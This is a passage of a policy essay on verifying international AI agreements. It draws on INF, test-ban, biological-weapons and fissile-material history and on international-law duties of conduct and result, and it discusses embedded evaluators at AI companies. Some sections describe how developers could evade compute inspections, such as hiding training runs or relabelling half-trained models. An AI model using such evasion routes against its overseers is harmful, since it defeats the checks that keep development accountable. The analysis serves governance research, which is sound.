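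The INF talks partly support this. Every proposed ceiling led to further arguments, over British and French missiles, Alaska, or whether the Americans could convert surplus missiles to shorter ranges. A complete ban made the Alaska dispute irrelevant, and the Americans gave up conversion as part of the deal. But a focal point can only help two governments find an agreement if they both want one. Reagan had proposed zero for the SS-20 and its American counterparts in 1981, and the Soviets, who would have to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, took almost six years to accept it.

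### The only country with ten missiles

The case against a complete ban is that it makes successful cheating more valuable. Ten hidden missiles give a country a 10% advantage over a rival if each has 100 declared ones, but a monopoly if neither is supposed to have any.

Schelling himself raised this problem in a 2009 essay against complete nuclear disarmament, which First Things (2009) quotes. He expected about a dozen countries to keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to prepare to strike each other's nuclear facilities first. In a crisis, he wrote, "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

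Under the earlier payoffs, restraint is worth 3 to each side and cheating is worth 4, or 1 if the other side detects it in time. With a 20% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.4 on average. Suppose a complete ban doubles the chance of detection to 40% but raises the value of undetected cheating to 10. Cheating is then worth 6.4 on average, so the temptation to cheat grows even though detection is twice as likely.

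This was a smaller problem for the INF Treaty, because it banned only one class of weapon. Nitze said NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, so a few hundred hidden SS-20s couldn't have given the Soviets a monopoly. The Soviets could also aim long-range missiles at the same targets, which reduced the value of both cheating and the ban. A complete ban is therefore safer when the honest side has other capabilities to rely on.

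### No new training

An AI agreement can't easily ban chips, because hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users depend on them. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still chose to allow chips to preserve the safe uses of existing models.

The parties could instead forbid all new training on declared chips and let people keep running existing models. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a looser version that bans only large training runs and allows small experiments. The complete ban would give up more but could be simpler to police.

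Suppose a developer secretly trains a model on 1,000 H200 chips for 60 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, this uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap. If inspectors check what the chips are doing on a random 5% of days, they have about a 95% chance of seeing the training at least once. Seeing it once would prove a violation of a complete ban, but not of a cap on the size of each run, because one day of training on these chips uses only about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. To prove that the developer exceeded the cap, inspectors would have to show that enough separate days belonged to the same run.

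A developer could also train a model halfway, move it to another data center and declare it a new one. Harack and colleagues describe a possible safeguard in which developers would have to show that a new model's starting weights came from a declared source of random numbers, which they could not do for a half-trained model. A complete ban would not require this check.

A licensing system can give a ceiling some of the same advantage. Under the institute's draft, developers need approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so an unapproved run above that threshold is illegal even if it is far below the cap. Harack and colleagues suggest another compromise for military AI, in which rivals would do all their major development in large data centers with known locations and use other sites only to run models. Any training at the other sites would be a violation, however small, as with missiles outside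 their declared bases.

It isn't always clear what counts as training, though. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model while it attempts problems, so an inspector checking briefly might see only ordinary use. Some systems keep learning while people use them. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model, needs so little computing that Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread. A complete ban would also stop people from training harmless weather models and from fine-tuning an existing model to remove a newly discovered hazard.

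The ban would leave everyone with the models they already had, so a cheater wouldn't start with a monopoly on capable AI. But each secret improvement would increase its lead, and the others could resume training on their existing chips within days. Governments might therefore prepare for a sudden race, much as Schelling feared they would in a world without nuclear weapons.

### Slowing large training runs or stopping them

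Harack and colleagues distinguish two ways to enforce a limit on very large models. Blunt controls change the chips or their arrangement to make large training runs slower and more expensive. Examples are the proposal to allow only small groups of chips with slow outside connections and a limit on how many chips can be in one place. Fine-grained controls examine the computations themselves. For instance, a developer might submit its training plan to a facility that both sides trust, and the developer's chips would stay locked until the plan passed.

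| | Blunt controls | Fine-grained controls |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors learn | How the hardware is arranged | Details of the computation, preferably through automated checks |
| Effect on lawful work | Slows some of it | Leaves most of it alone |
| Effect on large models | Makes them costlier | Could stop them |
| If the limit changes | Someone may have to rearrange the hardware | The parties can change the rule being checked |

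Blunt controls reveal little sensitive information, so rival armies might accept them sooner. But Harack and colleagues think these controls probably can't achieve a true ban. They cite Scher and Thiergart's work on arranging hardware so that a forbidden run costs about 100 times as much. That would raise the price of a 10^24 FLOP run from around $1 million to about $100 million. Many companies would give up at that price, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might pay it.

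Blunt controls are even less suited to a ban on all training than to a size limit, because a small run fits inside one permitted group of chips and never uses the slow connection between groups. Inspectors would have to look at what the chips were doing. They might need to learn less than under a size limit, since they would only have to tell training from other work, but the hardest cases, such as reinforcement learning, may still require a close look at the computation.

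### Where does superintelligence begin?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft bans all superintelligence, but inspectors couldn't recognize a superintelligence the way they could recognize an SS-20 missile. The draft therefore relies on a compute ceiling to enforce the ban, so inspectors would still have to measure and count.

It is also unclear whether superintelligence has a precise threshold. AI might become superhuman at programming years before it is superhuman at persuasion or military planning, and governments could disagree about which ability put a model over the threshold. A government whose own model was close to it would have a strong reason to define superintelligence more narrowly. The United States and Russia couldn't settle a dispute over a missile's range even though the treaty gave the limit in kilometers.

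The INF negotiators reduced a similar problem by banning more than the missiles they feared most. The Americans insisted on including shorter-range missiles because, from the right locations, these could hit many of the SS-20's targets. A ban on all new training would similarly set the limit well short of superintelligence, at a line inspectors have a better chance of recognizing. But it would leave a danger in place if a model trained before the ban turned out to be dangerous, or if thousands of its copies could do together what one could not. Scher accepts that if dangerous models already exist, the line has to be elsewhere, and inspectors would then have to check what people do with those models.

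## Duties to take care and duties to achieve a result

Suppose a government bans all new AI training and pays inspectors to enforce the ban, but a company hides a training run from them. Whether the government has broken its agreement with other states depends on what it promised. An obligation of result is a duty to bring about or avoid a stated outcome, so a state that doesn't do so has broken it, however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct is a duty to make a proper effort toward an outcome, so a state that made that effort has met it even if the outcome wasn't achieved.

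The distinction comes from French contract law. According to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, the scholar Demogue proposed it at the beginning of the twentieth century. A railway that agrees to deliver a parcel must deliver it, whereas a doctor must treat a patient carefully but doesn't have to cure them.

### Roberto Ago's draft

Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist, tried to write the distinction into the general law of state responsibility in the 1970s. He was preparing rules for the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafts them. His proposals included separate articles on failing to follow a specific course of conduct and failing to achieve a particular result.

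Ago gave the terms a different meaning. For him, a duty of conduct required a state to take a specific step, such as passing a certain law, while a duty of result let it choose its own means. A state broke a duty of conduct as soon as it skipped the required step, so this duty was the stricter of the two, whereas in French law it was the more lenient. The French lawyer Pierre-Marie Dupuy, who examined Ago's scheme in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification* (1999), was among its critics.

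The International Law Commission dropped Ago's articles from its final text in 2001. Under Article 12 of that text, a state is in breach when its act doesn't conform to what the obligation requires, whatever the obligation's character. The Commission kept categories of obligation only where they changed the legal consequences, and this distinction didn't, since a state that breaks either kind of duty has to stop and make amends. But the distinction still helps to decide whether a state has broken its duty, and courts now use it for that, in the French sense.

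### How much effort is enough?

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled in 2007 that the killings were not Serbia's own acts but that it had broken its duty to prevent genocide. The judges said a state doesn't have to succeed in preventing genocide, but must use all the means reasonably available to it. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army and couldn't show that it had done anything to stop the massacre. Arguing that an effort would have failed anyway was no excuse. A state with more influence has to do more. By this standard, a government would have to take a lot of care in overseeing an AI developer that depends on its contracts and permits.

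A state can't meet a duty of care just by passing a law. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay over two mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river the countries share. The ICJ held in 2010 that due diligence, the usual legal name for proper effort, also requires a state to enforce its rules with some vigilance and to monitor private operators. Uruguay lost on procedure because it hadn't given the required notice before authorizing the mills, but it won on pollution because Argentina couldn't prove that it had been careless. Argentina at least had access to the river, whereas a government that accused a rival of careless AI regulation would need evidence from inside the rival's agencies.

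The required effort can also rise over time. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea issued an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies. It said that riskier activities require more care, and that new scientific or technical discoveries may make today's measures inadequate. A duty that rises this way would suit AI, because a fixed compute threshold protects less each year unless someone revises it. The chamber also wanted to stop companies from seeking out sponsoring states with weaker duties, something AI developers might also be tempted to do.

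The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025, which was unanimous according to the American Society of International Law, finds both duties to achieve a result and duties to take care in the climate treaties. According to A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, the duty to adopt national policies requires a result, while the duty to cooperate on technology to cut emissions requires best efforts. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that a private company's emissions don't count as the state's own conduct, but that the state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the company with due diligence. According to *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, diligence depends on what is reasonable in that state's circumstances, so a court could judge two countries with the same rules differently.

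### One prohibition in three wordings

Negotiators who want to prevent the cyberattack model could write any of these:

- **Compute:** Each party guarantees that nobody under its jurisdiction or control will train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- **Capability:** Each party guarantees that nobody under its jurisdiction or control will develop a model that can shut down a power grid.
- **Effort:** Each party will take all appropriate measures to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction or control from developing a model that can shut down a power grid.

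| | What proves a breach | Who can observe it | Does the state answer for a private company's act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip records that show a run above the limit | Inspectors in monitored data centers | Yes, however careful the state was |
| Capability | A test in which the model carries out the attack | Testers with access to the model, usually the developer and its own government | Yes, however careful the state was |
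| Effort | A missing law, an inspectorate without staff, a warning that officials ignored | Anyone can read the law, but mostly insiders see how officials enforce it | Only for the state's own failure to prevent it |

The answers in the last column depend on the word "guarantees". If the text said only that "no party shall train" such a model, a state would be responsible for its own agencies and for companies acting on its instructions or under its control, but not usually for an independent company. It would also be responsible for an official who exceeded orders, because the Commission's articles, reproduced in ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, treat that official's conduct as the state's. "Shall ensure" carries a different risk, because it could be read as requiring only effort. The law of the sea requires sponsoring states to ensure that their mining companies follow the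 rules, and the seabed chamber read this as a duty to do their utmost.

Suppose a company in a well-regulated country fakes its records and secretly trains the cyberattack model with 10^25 FLOP. The country has broken the compute and capability wordings but probably not the effort wording. Another country has no AI law, but nobody there has built such a model yet. It has kept both guarantees, perhaps by luck, although it is the more worrying of the two countries.

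In the Genocide case, the International Court of Justice said that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide, which is a duty to take care, only if a genocide actually takes place. If a court treated an AI treaty the same way, a government could ignore its duty to take care for years and be in breach only once a company had built a prohibited model. The treaty should therefore say that failing to take the required measures is itself a breach.

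Negotiators can make a duty to take care easier to verify by turning part of it into small duties to achieve a result. Each party might have to pass a licensing law within a year, appoint an inspectorate with a stated budget, and report any unlicensed large training run within three days of discovering it. A foreign embassy could check the first two. The rest of the duty is harder to judge. If an inspectorate approves 400 license applications and refuses none, the developers may all be careful, or the inspectors may not be reading the applications. An outsider would need to see some of the files to tell which.

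An AI treaty could also shift the burden of proof. Argentina had to prove that Uruguay was careless, but the treaty could presume carelessness once inspectors find a prohibited model and let the state show what it had done to prevent it. The EU's AI Act similarly uses a presumption for models above its compute threshold. The treaty's presumption wouldn't help until somebody found a model.

### How existing treaties are worded

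The first binding international treaty on AI consists almost entirely of duties to make an effort. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that activities with AI systems are consistent with human rights obligations. The wording on democracy is even weaker, since parties need only adopt measures "that seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions.

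States have a lot of freedom to choose those measures. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), existing laws may be enough, and guidance without legal force can count. The clause closest to a prohibition requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban and deciding against it.

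Outsiders can easily check some of the treaty's duties. It requires each party to report within two years of joining, and to set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance (Council of Europe, 2024). There are no international inspections. The treaty also excludes national defense, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. A military laboratory could build the cyberattack model without breaching the treaty, and so could most private laboratories if they kept the model to themselves.

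Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, each state declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Arms treaties are much stricter. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to develop or use chemical weapons. In the 1963 test ban, each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the forbidden explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, which covers private explosions as well as the state's own. The Biological Weapons Convention combines a flat ban on the state's own weapons with a duty to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent them on its territory. That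 combination would work for AI too, because a government can promise outright that its army won't build a prohibited model but can only try to stop everyone else.

### Evaluators inside the companies

To check whether a company has met a duty to take care, somebody has to observe its efforts. A few outsiders, called embedded evaluators, have recently begun to do this inside AI companies, with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. They can therefore notice if managers overruled a safety team or skipped a test, which an inspector who only counts chips would miss.

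In October 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

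METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how much redaction can matter. The evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

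This arrangement is useful to readers who already trust METR, because they learn its conclusion and roughly how much of the support for it is missing. A foreign government that doesn't trust METR learns much less, because it can't check whether it would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

Some critics at home don't trust the arrangement either. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access, but more access wouldn't resolve the objection about authority.

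Another problem is who pays the evaluator. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

### What would a foreign government need?

Beijing would probably want a law or treaty to guarantee the evaluators' access, so that neither the company nor Washington could end it just as something went wrong. It would also want a say in choosing the evaluators, and Washington would want the same for evaluators in Chinese companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft requires inspectors to be acceptable to both sides, and the same rule could apply to evaluators. Evaluators would also need common standards for what they may see and must report, which Anthropic says don't yet exist.

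Redactions would be the hardest part. Anthropic removed evidence because it could help competitors, and it would be even less willing to help a rival government. A small panel with members from both countries might read the full evidence in a secure room and report only whether it supports the published conclusion, but the Chinese members would still learn the redacted information. Automated checks in a neutral data center would be safer for some evidence, though software can't judge whether managers took a warning seriously.

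Courts haven't solved the problem of states withholding evidence either. In the Genocide case, Serbia supplied the minutes of its top defense council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the ICJ to demand uncensored copies, but the judges declined. An AI treaty could instead count unexplained redactions against the state that allows them.

Even perfect evaluators in every company could check only part of a government's duty, because they see what the developer does, while the treaty binds the state. If METR warned of a dangerous training run, a foreign government would need to know whether the warning reached American officials and what they did about it. It would also want to know what happens in military laboratories, where neither company can admit anyone.

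### Does a duty of effort excuse failure?

Critics of conduct duties say these duties let a state fail without consequences. The law partly supports them. In its seabed opinion, the chamber accepted that a state sponsoring a mining company isn't liable for damage the company causes if the state was diligent, so the victims may go uncompensated if the company can't pay. Bosnia won its claim that Serbia failed to prevent the genocide but got no compensation, because the ICJ wasn't convinced that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted it. If an AI model shut down a power grid, evidence that a state had tried to prevent this would do little for the people who lost electricity.

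Defenders reply that governments won't guarantee something they can't control. Suppose that, even with a careful government, there is a 5% chance each year that some company on its territory secretly builds a prohibited model. Over ten years, the government has about a 40% chance of breaking a strict guarantee. If a breach could lead to sanctions, or even to the sabotage that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft allows, many governments would prefer not to sign. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the people who prepared that convention had a similar argument for a looser framework, which was that states would be more willing to be bound by it. Stoyanova adds that abstract wording doesn't have to mean weaker obligations, because human rights law can fill in the details.

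The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States but not China. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists only one, by the European Union. Lenient wording may have helped to get signatures, but it hasn't yet been enough to bring the convention into force.

The defenders' argument is also much stronger for capabilities than for compute. A government that controls building permits and the power supply can come close to guaranteeing that nobody on its territory runs 100,000 chips on a forbidden job for a month, but it can't guarantee that no small team will find a dangerous capability in a modest model. It would be reasonable to require the government to prevent forbidden large training runs, but only to make an effort to prevent dangerous capabilities.

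A treaty with an effort clause can also attach consequences to a failure. Whether or not a state was careless, the treaty could require it to report a prohibited model within days of discovering it and stop anyone from using it. The treaty could also require the state to let inspectors confirm that the developer has deleted the declared copies, although they couldn't rule out a hidden one. A government that had done its best could accept those duties without admitting fault.

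## When the demand for verification blocks an agreement

A government that doesn't want an agreement can usually avoid saying so by objecting that nobody could verify the agreement, or by demanding inspections that it expects the other side to refuse. Other governments raise the same objections sincerely, in much the same words.

Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) follows the nuclear test ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher argues that people often choose a verification standard for its effect on an agreement's chances, not for security alone. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 senators want a treaty on almost any terms, 30 would reject every version, and 20 will support it if they trust the monitoring. Ratification takes 67 votes, so supporters need 17 of those 20. They promise excellent monitoring, and opponents reply that the monitoring has gaps. The whole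 debate is then about verification, although it decides only 20 votes.

Presidents can also use demands for verification to block an agreement. During the missile talks that began in 1969, Nixon told his chief negotiator to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known this condition had almost no chance of being accepted.

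### The test ban vote

On October 13, 1999, the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning all nuclear tests. Opponents said other countries could carry out useful tests in secret. They also said the United States might need tests to keep its own weapons reliable, an objection that better monitoring couldn't resolve.

A week before the vote, the main American societies of geophysicists and seismologists said they were confident in the world's combined ability to monitor the ban (American Geophysical Union and Seismological Society of America's *Capability to Monitor the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999)). Nobody claimed that monitors could detect everything. The director of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, testified that tests below a kiloton could help with certain designs and would probably escape detection. A campaigner for the treaty replied in Arms Control Association's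 *What Went Wrong* that tests below a few hundred tons can't properly assess a modern two-stage weapon. So the two sides disagreed less about seismology than about how much a country could learn from a very small explosion.

Some of the treaty's opponents had motives other than verification. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for almost two years to hold hearings on it unless President Clinton first submitted two unrelated agreements, one of them on climate. *The Right Thing for Our Country*, a Washington Examiner account sympathetic to the opponents, reports that 16 of the 17 Republican senators facing reelection in 2000 were happy to defeat the treaty in 1999 because they hoped to keep it out of their campaigns. When 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, a small group of conservatives refused. One of them, Bob Smith, told the Senate that a delay would let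 the White House claim victory, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

But many senators seem to have changed their minds on the merits. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, briefed them privately on the treaty's flaws, and the majority leader said nobody had influenced him more. Richard Lugar, usually the administration's most reliable Republican ally on foreign policy, also came out against it.

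The opponents' actions were more revealing than their arguments. Many still wanted the United States to continue its own testing moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). A moratorium gives the United States no right to inspect other countries, so these senators could accept restraint without new checks, at least while Washington was free to end it. Members of Congress also tried in 1998 and in late 1999 to cut off US funding for the treaty's monitoring network. The United States was paying about a quarter of a $74.7 million budget, and anyone worried mainly about hidden tests should have wanted it to pay more.

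### Inspecting the germ laboratories

In July 2001, negotiators were close to adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002), speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a decision. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, then rejected the draft.

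Mahley's argument in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was serious. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognizable factories, which inspectors can list in full and visit regularly. But almost any sizable biological facility could make weapons, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites and declares 500, and inspectors visit 50 a year. If the illegal work is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, the inspectors have a 0.5% chance of visiting the right site each year. Mahley added that visits could expose companies' trade secrets and American defenses against germ weapons.

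In *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the rejection, Rosenberg answers that the protocol was never meant to catch cheats that way. A cheat would prefer to hide its program inside a commercial plant, which would give it an excuse to buy the equipment. If the plant were open to visits, the cheat would probably move to a secret site, where any sign of activity would look suspicious. Mahley had made a similar point to Congress the previous September, under the Clinton administration. He testified that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the convention verifiable, but that more openness could complicate cheating. He was also confident that inspectors could protect confidential information.

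The United States had helped to weaken the draft it was now criticizing as weak. Rosenberg reports that American negotiators insisted on loopholes for biodefense sites and opposed declaring any production plants except those that made vaccines. They were also responsible for a ban on sampling during visits. Other countries reported 12 trial visits, while the United States reported none. Those countries concluded each time that such visits would increase confidence and could be carried out while protecting secrets.

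Mahley said that "no modification" of the protocol's mechanisms would make them work. The biology was the same as when he had testified ten months earlier, but a new administration was in office. Secrecy was probably also part of the reason. That September, American journalists revealed several secret biodefense projects, including a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. The US government may have had a sincere reason to keep inspectors away from such work, but it couldn't explain it in public.

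Its alternative, announced in November, included national criminal laws, a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and a code of ethics for scientists. John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief, said the United States would not enter agreements that allowed rogue states to develop biological weapons. Pearson and colleagues suggest holding the American proposals to the same standard, which a code of ethics would fail. They also describe a press conference where a journalist repeatedly asked Bolton whether the United States would use the convention's existing procedures against the members he had accused of cheating, and he didn't say.

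### A ban without inspectors

The same administration took almost the reverse position on nuclear material in 2004. For nearly a decade, the United States had urged other countries to negotiate a verifiable treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. On July 29, Ambassador Jackie Sanders said the United States still wanted the ban, but that a policy review had raised serious doubts about whether anyone could verify it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Shifts Fissile Material Ban Policy*.

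The government argued that adequate inspections would be so extensive that they could harm "core national security interests" (quoted in du Preez 2005, *The Fissban*), and so expensive that many countries would hesitate to accept them. Even with such inspections, it said, it wouldn't have high confidence in the results. According to an American statement that October, republished by the Acronym Institute, leaving verification out would let countries finish the treaty "far faster".

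Both sides had technical arguments. International inspectors already monitored enrichment plants in countries without nuclear weapons, and Australia proposed a narrower system covering only newly produced material and the facilities that made it (Tyson, 2004). But a small hidden enrichment plant is hard to find, and inspectors at declared plants wouldn't see it. Washington sent a team of experts to explain its conclusion, which suggests it wasn't objecting only to cause a delay.

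The policy also suited American interests. The United States had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, so it would have given up little under a ban. But inspections might have come uncomfortably close to the fuel for its nuclear submarines. Critics at the Arms Control Association called the new policy "trust, but don't verify".

In 2009 the Obama administration accepted negotiations on an effectively verifiable fissile material cutoff treaty. Ford (2009) wrote in *FMCT Verification* that the administration had not explained why the earlier finding, that such a treaty could not be effectively verified, was wrong. Ford had worked in the State Department's verification bureau under Bush, so he wasn't neutral, but the complaint is fair. The change didn't produce a treaty, because Pakistan blocked the talks. A ban on new production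 of fissile material would have left India with a larger stockpile than Pakistan's.

### Weapons in orbit

Russia and China proposed a treaty in 2008 that would ban placing weapons in space and using force against satellites. The United States objected that nobody could verify compliance, and pointed out that the draft allowed countries to build and store ground-based missiles for destroying satellites, which China had tested the year before.

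Both objections had merit. A satellite that can approach another to refuel it can also disable it, and observers on the ground may not be able to tell which it is meant to do. The draft contained no verification measures and left them for a possible later protocol, as did Russia and China's 2014 revision.

But Washington had also said in its 2006 space policy that it would oppose new legal limits on American use of space, which would have ruled out even a verifiable treaty. Earlier, the Reagan administration had similarly called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, and SIPRI cites an analysis that found many Reagan officials opposed any such agreement, verifiable or not.

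The American position became more specific in 2022, when the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites and invited others to do the same. Such tests are easy to detect because radar can track the debris. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against. They objected that it left out weapons stationed in space, but the broader ban they preferred had no means of verification.

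### Bans first, inspectors later

For decades, the Soviet Union proposed banning weapons first and settling enforcement later. In June 1946, the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with the United States giving up its bombs only as the controls took effect. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterward. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet, so his plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union.

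A later Soviet ambassador complained that the Americans wanted to settle verification before there was an agreement to verify, and compared this to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The Americans would reply that there is no point in reaching an agreement that will fail for lack of verification.

A state that proposes sweeping bans and calls inspection espionage can appear to want peace more than its rivals do, at little risk of having to disarm. The Soviet fear of spying was still reasonable. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. He and his advisers did fear a surprise attack, but the US Air Force was also short of accurate targets for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces, and the photographs would have supplied them.

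SIPRI's count of past proposals doesn't support the common American claim that the Soviets would never discuss on-site inspection. Six of the 9 Soviet verification proposals included intrusive measures, compared with 20 of the 22 American ones. In May 1955, the Soviets offered to let international inspectors set up posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament. The American delegate welcomed the change, but the United States then suspended the talks, withdrew its own earlier positions and proposed Open Skies instead. The Soviet offer may have been inadequate, but the Americans stopped negotiating just as the Soviets began to meet their main demand.

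### When the suspicious were right

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a defense against incoming missiles. This one was hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

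People who had called Soviet assurances worthless were right about the Krasnoyarsk radar. But satellites found it years before it could have worked, so the case isn't a good argument for refusing treaties without inspectors.

North Korea is a better case for the skeptics. American intelligence concluded in 2002 that the country was secretly enriching uranium. By 2007 the administration badly wanted a deal, and its chief negotiator suggested in public that North Korea's suspicious aluminum tubes might have had another purpose. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

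In *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, Ford (2011) uses this history to argue that wanting an agreement also distorts judgments about verification. Officials who need a diplomatic success have a reason to know less. President Clinton admitted in 1998 that automatic sanctions laws put "enormous pressure" on a government to "fudge" its findings about violations. Ford also cites Allied inspectors who ignored German rearmament between the world wars because their governments weren't prepared to respond. Like Coe and Vaynman, he sees a trade-off between how well checks work and whether a state will accept them. He thinks an uncertain deal is sometimes worth having and sometimes worse than no deal.

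### Four questions for an objector

Outsiders can't directly observe why a government objects to an agreement as unverifiable, but they can look at whether it says what verification would be enough, funds research toward it, accepts the same checks at home, and drops the objection once someone has met it.

| | Said what would suffice? | Supported better checks? | Accepted them at home? | Dropped the objection once met? |
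|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1999 | Mostly not | The government did, but some in Congress tried to cut the money | Yes, the network has stations in the United States | No, monitoring improved but the Senate hasn't voted again |
| Germ weapons protocol, 2001 | No | Offered other measures but reported no trial visits | No | Nobody met it |
| Nuclear material treaty, 2004 | No | Sent experts, but only to explain why checks would fail | No | A new administration dropped it without explaining why |
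| Space weapons treaty, 2008 | Not until 2022, for a narrower rule | Tracks satellites, mainly for its own purposes | Yes, for the narrower rule | Nobody met it |

The answers are evidence of motive, but not proof. Mahley may honestly have believed that no inspection system could work for biology. Nixon would have passed the first test because he named a condition, but the third would have been harder for him. When a senator suggested in those years that Americans might not want communists in their defense plants either, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that Lockheed probably wouldn't want Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

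People within a government also have different motives. Of the senators who voted against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, some were worried about small tests, some about the reliability of American weapons and some about the next election.

It also helps to ask whether the standard fits the objector's other beliefs. In the earlier payoff table, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. If an official insists on a 95% chance, a secret lead would have to be worth 41 instead of 4 for cheating to match the 3 from restraint:

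41 × 5% + 1 × 95% = 3

That estimate may be sensible for a technology that could decide a war. But an official who calls the dangers of advanced AI speculative, yet would accept only near-perfect monitoring, should explain why cheating would bring such a large advantage.

### What officials say about AI

In 2026 the two leading AI powers have mostly objected to limits on AI without mentioning verification. The White House science adviser told a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He cited bureaucracy, centralized control and the loss of national self-determination. In September, after Amodei and other company leaders called for slower development, China's Foreign Ministry described such calls as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What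 Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. Singer attributes this partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy, and thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies' models start to look dangerous. Leicht adds that President Trump had indicated he wasn't interested in pacing AI development either.

Those objections are at least candid. Even a perfect monitor for data centers wouldn't resolve either of them, so missing technology isn't yet the main obstacle to a binding agreement. It would matter more if the governments decided they wanted limits, which their new dialogue on AI makes a little more likely.

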